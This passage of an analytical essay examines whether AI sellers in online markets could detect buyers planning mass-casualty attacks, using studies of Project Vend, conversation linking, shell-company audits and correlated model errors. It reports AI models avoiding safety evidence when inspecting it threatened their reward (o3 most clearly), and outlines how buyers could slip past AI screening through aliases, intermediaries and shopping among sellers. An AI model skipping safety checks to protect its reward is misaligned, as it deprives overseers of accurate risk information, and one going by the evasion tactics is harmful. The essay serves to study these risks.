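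These results are limited evidence about AI sellers. The customers were playing, and the models date from 2025. Anthropic thinks many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A seller with other training could be harder to fool. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the second phase introduced its changes together, so it does not show how much the newer models contributed. Some models have built up substantial wealth in Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the business, but that doesn't prove they can recognize a false story. The public figures from iLands, the agent marketplace described in the first section, don't prove it either, because they count agents and sales rather than deceptions.

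Competition might make AI sellers harder to cheat without making them better at recognising dangerous buyers. An agent that gives too many discounts runs out of money, so the agents that survive will probably be careful about prices. But an agent that believes a buyer's false story about what an order is for still gets paid, and it discovers the mistake only if an attack follows and it can connect the attack to the order.

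Anthropic found that making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering, was among the most effective changes to the shop. An AI seller could similarly have a rule that it never accepts certain orders without checking specific claims, however convincing the buyer is. This would help with claims that public sources can confirm, but they can rarely confirm a buyer's intention.

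### Pooling records across copies

An AI seller might run many copies of the same agent, and the copies could share one customer file. The seller could then compare the orders, messages and payments from every copy and group orders that seem to belong to one buyer or project. Human sellers could share records too, but they would have to trust one another with their customers and spend time comparing the records.

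Suppose a buyer places three partial orders with a seller that has 100 copies, each order assigned to a copy at random. The chance that the same copy receives all three is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that some copy receives at least two is about 3%. If the copies share a file of orders, the seller can always see all three together.

Even with the orders in one file, the seller would still have to recognise that they belong together. A file of 1,000 orders contains about 500,000 possible pairs, and a file of 100,000 contains about 5 billion. If the seller wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, the smaller file would produce an average of 0.5 false links and the larger one about 5,000. The extra records would help only if the linking method were accurate enough to handle that many pairs.

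Pham and colleagues tested this kind of grouping on anonymous conversations. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if each group contains most of one person's conversations and few of anyone else's. Their best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the programming sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 on the general chats, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. The groups were therefore informative but contained many errors.

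In their separate test of matching conversations to known people, adding older records did not always improve the results and sometimes worsened them, because there were more people to confuse with one another. Lermen and colleagues found a more gradual decline, with recall at 90% precision falling from 68% to 55% as the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates.

Pooling information would give the seller more facts but not better judgement, because copies of one agent are poor at catching one another's mistakes. Anthropic observed that its chief executive agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A buyer's story that fools one copy will probably fool the others, so having ten copies review an order does not provide ten independent checks.

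Investigators who seized a shared file would learn about every copy's customers at once, and someone who gained access could add false entries. Customers might also avoid a seller that kept such a file, since sellers of the criminal chatbots described earlier advertise privacy and reduced logging.

A buyer can counter pooling by hiring an intermediary, whose orders the seller might link correctly without learning which client each was for.

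### Careless and disciplined buyers

A seller is more likely to find a link when a buyer returns often, because the buyer has to make only one mistake. If each conversation with a careless buyer has a 5% chance of revealing a link, and the chances are independent, the seller has a 64% chance of finding at least one link in 20 conversations. If the buyer is disciplined and the chance per conversation is 0.5%, the seller's chance over 20 conversations is about 10%. A buyer who places one order under a new alias gives the seller only one chance to find a link.

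Time also helps the seller, because a buyer cannot take back old messages. In one example, Pham and colleagues' system linked two conversations that were five months apart and mixed in with more than 40,000 others. An AI seller could reanalyse its old records whenever it obtained a better model. But a link found after the last order was delivered would come too late to prevent anything.

Buyers on criminal markets have long differed in how careful they are. *How darknet market users learned to worry more and love PGP* (Dwyer, Hallett and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,272 advice posts from the forums of five darknet markets active between 2013 and 2017. One user was already warning others that investigators might recognise their writing style, while others struggled to understand the encryption software the markets expected them to use.

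The two types of mass-casualty customer would probably differ in the same way. The last column of the table is an inference, because no experiment has tested these methods on real terrorists or state buyers.

| Source of information | Careless lone attacker or small group | Disciplined state service |
|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Good chance if they post elsewhere under their own name or an old alias | Poor, because staff can use new accounts and keep to the task |
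| Payment tracing | Fair if they buy cryptocurrency in their own name | Poor, because others can pay |
| Questioning | Fair, because they may boast, contradict themselves or reveal a grievance | Poor, because specialists can prepare plausible answers |
| Pooled records | Good if they keep returning for help | Fair, because a long project may still leave a pattern |

Terrorists vary in how carefully they buy. Aldawsari paid with his own debit card, while Aum Shinrikyo bought through companies. State buyers are not always disciplined. A state service's procedures, budgets and office hours can create the kind of regularity that exposed the Zcash founders and miners. To stay hidden, the service also needs every employee and contractor who deals with the seller to be disciplined.

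Still, the seller's extra information would be most useful for identifying the buyers least able to carry out a large attack. Suppose that four of the five mass-casualty customers in the earlier example are careless and cause an average loss of $5 million each, while the fifth is a state programme with an expected loss of $30 million. The average across all five is still $10 million. If the seller recognises three of the careless customers but misses the state programme, it refuses 60% of its mass-casualty customers but avoids only 30% of its expected loss.

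## Screening costs and buyers who try the next seller

A buyer refused by one AI seller can take the same order to another. If each seller independently refuses a mass-casualty customer 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of n sellers serves the customer is

1 − 0.9^n.

If each seller independently refuses 90% of the orders it ought to refuse, a mass-casualty customer has about a 65% chance of finding a willing seller among ten and a 96% chance among thirty. On average, the customer succeeds at the tenth attempt, and sellers eventually serve nearly every such customer who keeps asking.

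### Shopping around in practice

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured how long such a search takes. They posed as consultants who wanted shell companies, which do no real business but can hold bank accounts and hide their owners. International rules require sellers of these companies to collect proof of a customer's identity. The researchers sent more than 7,400 inquiries to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries and randomly varied the customer's profile.

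A customer with an unremarkable profile had to approach an average of 11.5 firms before one offered a company without asking for identification. If the profile suggested terrorist financing, the average was 18.5, which meant sending seven more emails. In a separate American sample, the averages were 9 and 17.4. One American firm told a customer with the terrorist-financing profile that his purpose could well be a front for funding terrorism, then added that it wouldn't consider the job for less than $5,000 a month.

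*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a repeat of the study in 2020–21 needed about 10 approaches on average, compared with 11 a decade earlier. The mix of firms had changed, so the small difference means little.

Shell-company sellers are mostly lawful businesses, but like an AI seller they deal with strangers by message. Their answers also differed by place. In eight of the countries and territories with at least 25 approaches, no firm offered an anonymous company, while American incorporation services often did. A buyer who knew where to ask would therefore need far fewer attempts than the average. If 3 of 30 AI sellers accepted everyone and the rest refused every mass-casualty customer, a customer choosing sellers at random would need about eight attempts on average, while a customer who already knew of one of the three would need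 one.

Sellers in some markets are much stricter. GAO's *Internet Firearm Sales* describes 72 attempts by undercover agents to buy guns from private sellers on ordinary websites. The agents either admitted that the law barred them from owning a gun or asked for delivery across state lines. None succeeded. In 29 cases the seller would not ship a gun, and in 27 the seller refused after learning why the buyer was barred. If each seller had a 10% chance of agreeing to serve a barred buyer, the chance of 27 refusals in a row would be only 6%.

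But the agents volunteered a fact that a real buyer could have withheld. On a dark-web market, where they did not disclose any such fact, they bought two guns in seven attempts. GAO warns that neither result can be generalised.

Repeated attempts also change the mix of buyers each seller meets. Shaffer, in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, describes the same effect in lending, where rejected applicants try other banks, which gives them more chances to pass as good risks. If every seller in the earlier example of 100,000 buyers used its check independently and refused buyers kept trying, the 5 mass-casualty customers would place ten orders each on average, and everyone else would place barely more than one.

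About 50 of 101,000 orders would then come from mass-casualty customers, roughly ten times the original share. A newcomer that served everybody would accept orders that each had a 0.05% chance of coming from such a customer, five times the refusal threshold in that example. Having no checks would therefore be more dangerous when other sellers have them.

### When the sellers are copies

The calculation changes if the sellers run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.7, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always fail together. The researchers estimate how many independent judges N copies are worth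 as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Across four families of models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and forty were worth hardly more.

The next table applies these correlations to sellers that each refuse 90% of mass-casualty customers. It uses a beta-binomial model, in which some stories are more likely to work than others, and the correlation sets how much their chances differ.

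| Correlation between sellers' errors | Served by at least one of 10 | Served by at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 65% | 96% |
| 0.40 (different models) | 31% | 41% |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 19% | 23% |
| 1 (complete agreement) | 10% | 10% |

The correlations come from small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the middle rows are only illustrative. They also assume that the buyer tells every seller the same story. If sellers agree completely, a story that fails with one fails with all of them, so trying more sellers doesn't help. But a buyer with ten unrelated stories, each with a 10% chance of working, again has a 65% chance that at least one works.

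If the sellers are copies that make the same decisions, a story that works on one works on all of them. If a customer needs five services from five sellers, and each seller has a 10% chance of accepting a dangerous order, the chance that all five accept at the first request is 1 in 100,000 if they judge independently, but 10% if they agree completely. The sellers accept the same number of dangerous orders on average in both cases, but copies accept or refuse the same customer together, which is worse if a project needs all five services.

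Real copies would not always give the same answer, because language models generate text partly at random. When Begin's team increased this randomness within a normal range, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Giving the copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without an apparent loss of accuracy. Sellers who did this would make fewer of the same mistakes, but a persistent buyer would have more chances to find a copy that accepted the request.

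Models from different companies may also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Ordinary buyers could be shut out in the same way, because most AI sellers may mistakenly find the same harmless order suspicious.

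Models can agree without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can fail together because some questions are hard, so how much of their agreement is "excess" depends on the baseline. Two unrelated sellers might likewise believe the same cover story because it is convincing.

### What screening costs a seller

Screening costs an AI seller money in several ways:

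- **False refusals.** In the earlier example, these cost about $1 million per 100,000 orders.
- **Time.** Online checks are cheap, but waiting for answers delays the sale.
- **Customers who leave when questioned.** If 5% of ordinary buyers do so, the seller loses another $5 million, five times the cost of the false refusals.
- **Records.** A file of customers' answers could help investigators find the customers and the seller, and could show what the seller knew.

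Nobody appears to have measured the last two costs for criminal sellers. One firm that sets up shell companies avoided the danger of keeping records by not keeping any. It told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

A seller that asks customers no questions would pick up those whom other sellers question or refuse. This could drive out screening, depending partly on what screening costs. In the bank lending model in *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness*, adding banks can make each bank less likely to screen when screening is cheap, and more likely to when it is expensive. An AI seller's checks would be fairly cheap, so the model gives reason to doubt that competition would make sellers more careful.

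The comparison with banks is limited because an AI seller that refuses an attacker may still suffer from the attack if another seller helps with it. A bank that rejects a bad borrower avoids the loss even if another bank makes the loan.

If 29 other sellers each independently refuse the customer 90% of the time, the chance that they all refuse is 0.9^29, or about 5%. One seller's refusal would then prevent the harm only about 5% of the time. In the running example, this would reduce the expected losses avoided by the check from $45 million to about $2.1 million. The check would still cost $6 million in false refusals and departing customers, so the seller would save money by asking nothing. If all 30 sellers were identical copies, they would refuse the same customers and the check would keep its full value.

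Fear of being caught changes this, because some losses fall only on the seller that took the order. In the shell-company study, the share of American firms offering a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the emails mentioned the US tax authority. For firms outside the US, mentioning penalties from the more distant international body that sets the rules had no statistically significant effect.

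But the American firms mostly reacted by not answering. The share that ignored the email rose from 73% to 80%, while the share asking for any identity document stayed at 2% to 3%. A threatened AI seller might similarly stop answering suspicious messages without getting better at identifying the senders.

Reputation could also favour screening. Ordinary criminals might avoid a seller likely to attract a major investigation, since their own money and messages would be at risk. Criminal forums likewise banned ransomware advertising in 2021 after it drew too much attention. But customers cannot see whom a seller has turned away, so they notice the nuisance of screening questions more easily than the safety they may provide.

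### Deliberate ignorance

Some sellers may not ask because they would rather not know. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose between two payouts for themselves and a stranger. Participants could find out for free whether the option that paid them more would hurt the stranger, but many chose not to look and acted more selfishly.

Later studies confirm the pattern. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. Not knowing gives people an excuse to be selfish, and Vu warns that moral appeals can encourage such ignorance by threatening people's self-image.

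Wilful blindness limits the excuse of not knowing, because US courts can treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a highly probable fact as if they knew it, much as the export rules do. This deters people who fear prison, but not an AI seller. There is also no good evidence that an AI model avoids information to protect its self-image.

An excuse could still help an AI seller, because a market operator might expel sellers that knowingly served terrorists but tolerate those that had been fooled.

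AI models sometimes avoid looking at safety evidence, mainly because looking carries a penalty. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. Across 50 scenarios, all four models inspected the evidence every time when there was no penalty, but in only 18% to 72% of cases when inspecting it deducted 60 points.

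One model, OpenAI's o3, behaved somewhat more like the human participants. Even when looking was free, it looked only 40% of the time if a bad finding would create a duty to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the launch. With the duty but without the threat of cancellation, it looked 86% of the time. It was therefore avoiding the threat to its reward more than the duty to fix the problem. An AI seller would face a similar threat, because it would lose the fee if it discovered that a customer was dangerous.

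None of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence mentioned wanting to remain ignorant, though Tafveez cautions that these explanations may not reveal every motive. The models in the wider test also responded much more to the severity of a possible problem than to its probability. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked at the evidence by at most 21 percentage points. A seller with this habit would investigate orders that sound alarming but might neglect ordinary-sounding ones that were more likely to be dangerous.

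This evidence applies only partly to AI sellers. In the test, the models were told what they could inspect and at what price, while an AI seller would have to notice for itself that something was missing.

### Blocklists and bans

Sellers could share a list of the buyers they had refused, but it would be useful only if they could recognise a buyer who returned under a new alias. The experiments on linking conversations in the previous section suggested recognition rates of roughly 10% for general chats and 60% for programming sessions.

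The next table assumes that every seller consults the list, that the customer has the same chance of being recognised on each new attempt, and that a seller that doesn't recognise the customer still refuses 90% of the time.

| Chance of recognising a listed customer | Served by at least one of 10 | Served by at least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 65% | 96% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% |
| 60% | 38% | 72% |

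A good list would therefore slow a mass-casualty customer down, but it would also spread one seller's mistakes to the others. Without a list, an ordinary buyer whom one seller wrongly refuses has a 99% chance of being accepted by the next, if the sellers judge independently. In the running example, more than 99% of the entries on the list after the first round of checks would be wrong. Every participating seller could lose a paying customer for each wrong entry, so sellers would soon be tempted to ignore the list.

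They would also have to decide who could add names and who could read the list. A rival could list another seller's best customers, and an attacker posing as several sellers could fill the list with false entries. Police could join and read it. A seller that didn't screen customers could use it to find people who needed a supplier. Requiring several sellers to confirm each entry would help only if those sellers were independent, since one participant can run many aliases and copies of one model tend to repeat the same error.

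Market-wide bans need less trust between sellers, because the market's operator can enforce them by controlling accounts and listings. In five of GAO's attempts to buy guns on ordinary websites, the sites froze the agents' accounts. On many darknet markets, however, an expelled buyer can return with just a new username and password. If AI sellers dealt with customers directly, there would be no operator to enforce a ban.

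A voluntary ban would fail if even one seller broke it. If 29 of 30 sellers refused every mass-casualty customer and one served everybody, a customer who tried them in random order would need an average of 15.5 attempts to find that one. If that seller advertised, the customer would find it immediately.

The other sellers might never learn who had broken the ban, because the sale would be private. They could test one another by posing as mass-casualty customers, but passing a test would not prove that a seller refused the real ones. Every test would also add a fake mass-casualty order to the orders that sellers have to judge.

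Copies of one model could trust one another more easily, because each could use its own judgement to predict what the others would do. But a copy would first have to know it was dealing with another copy. A shared cryptographic key could show that a message came from someone who held the key, but not that the sender still ran the same model with the same instructions.
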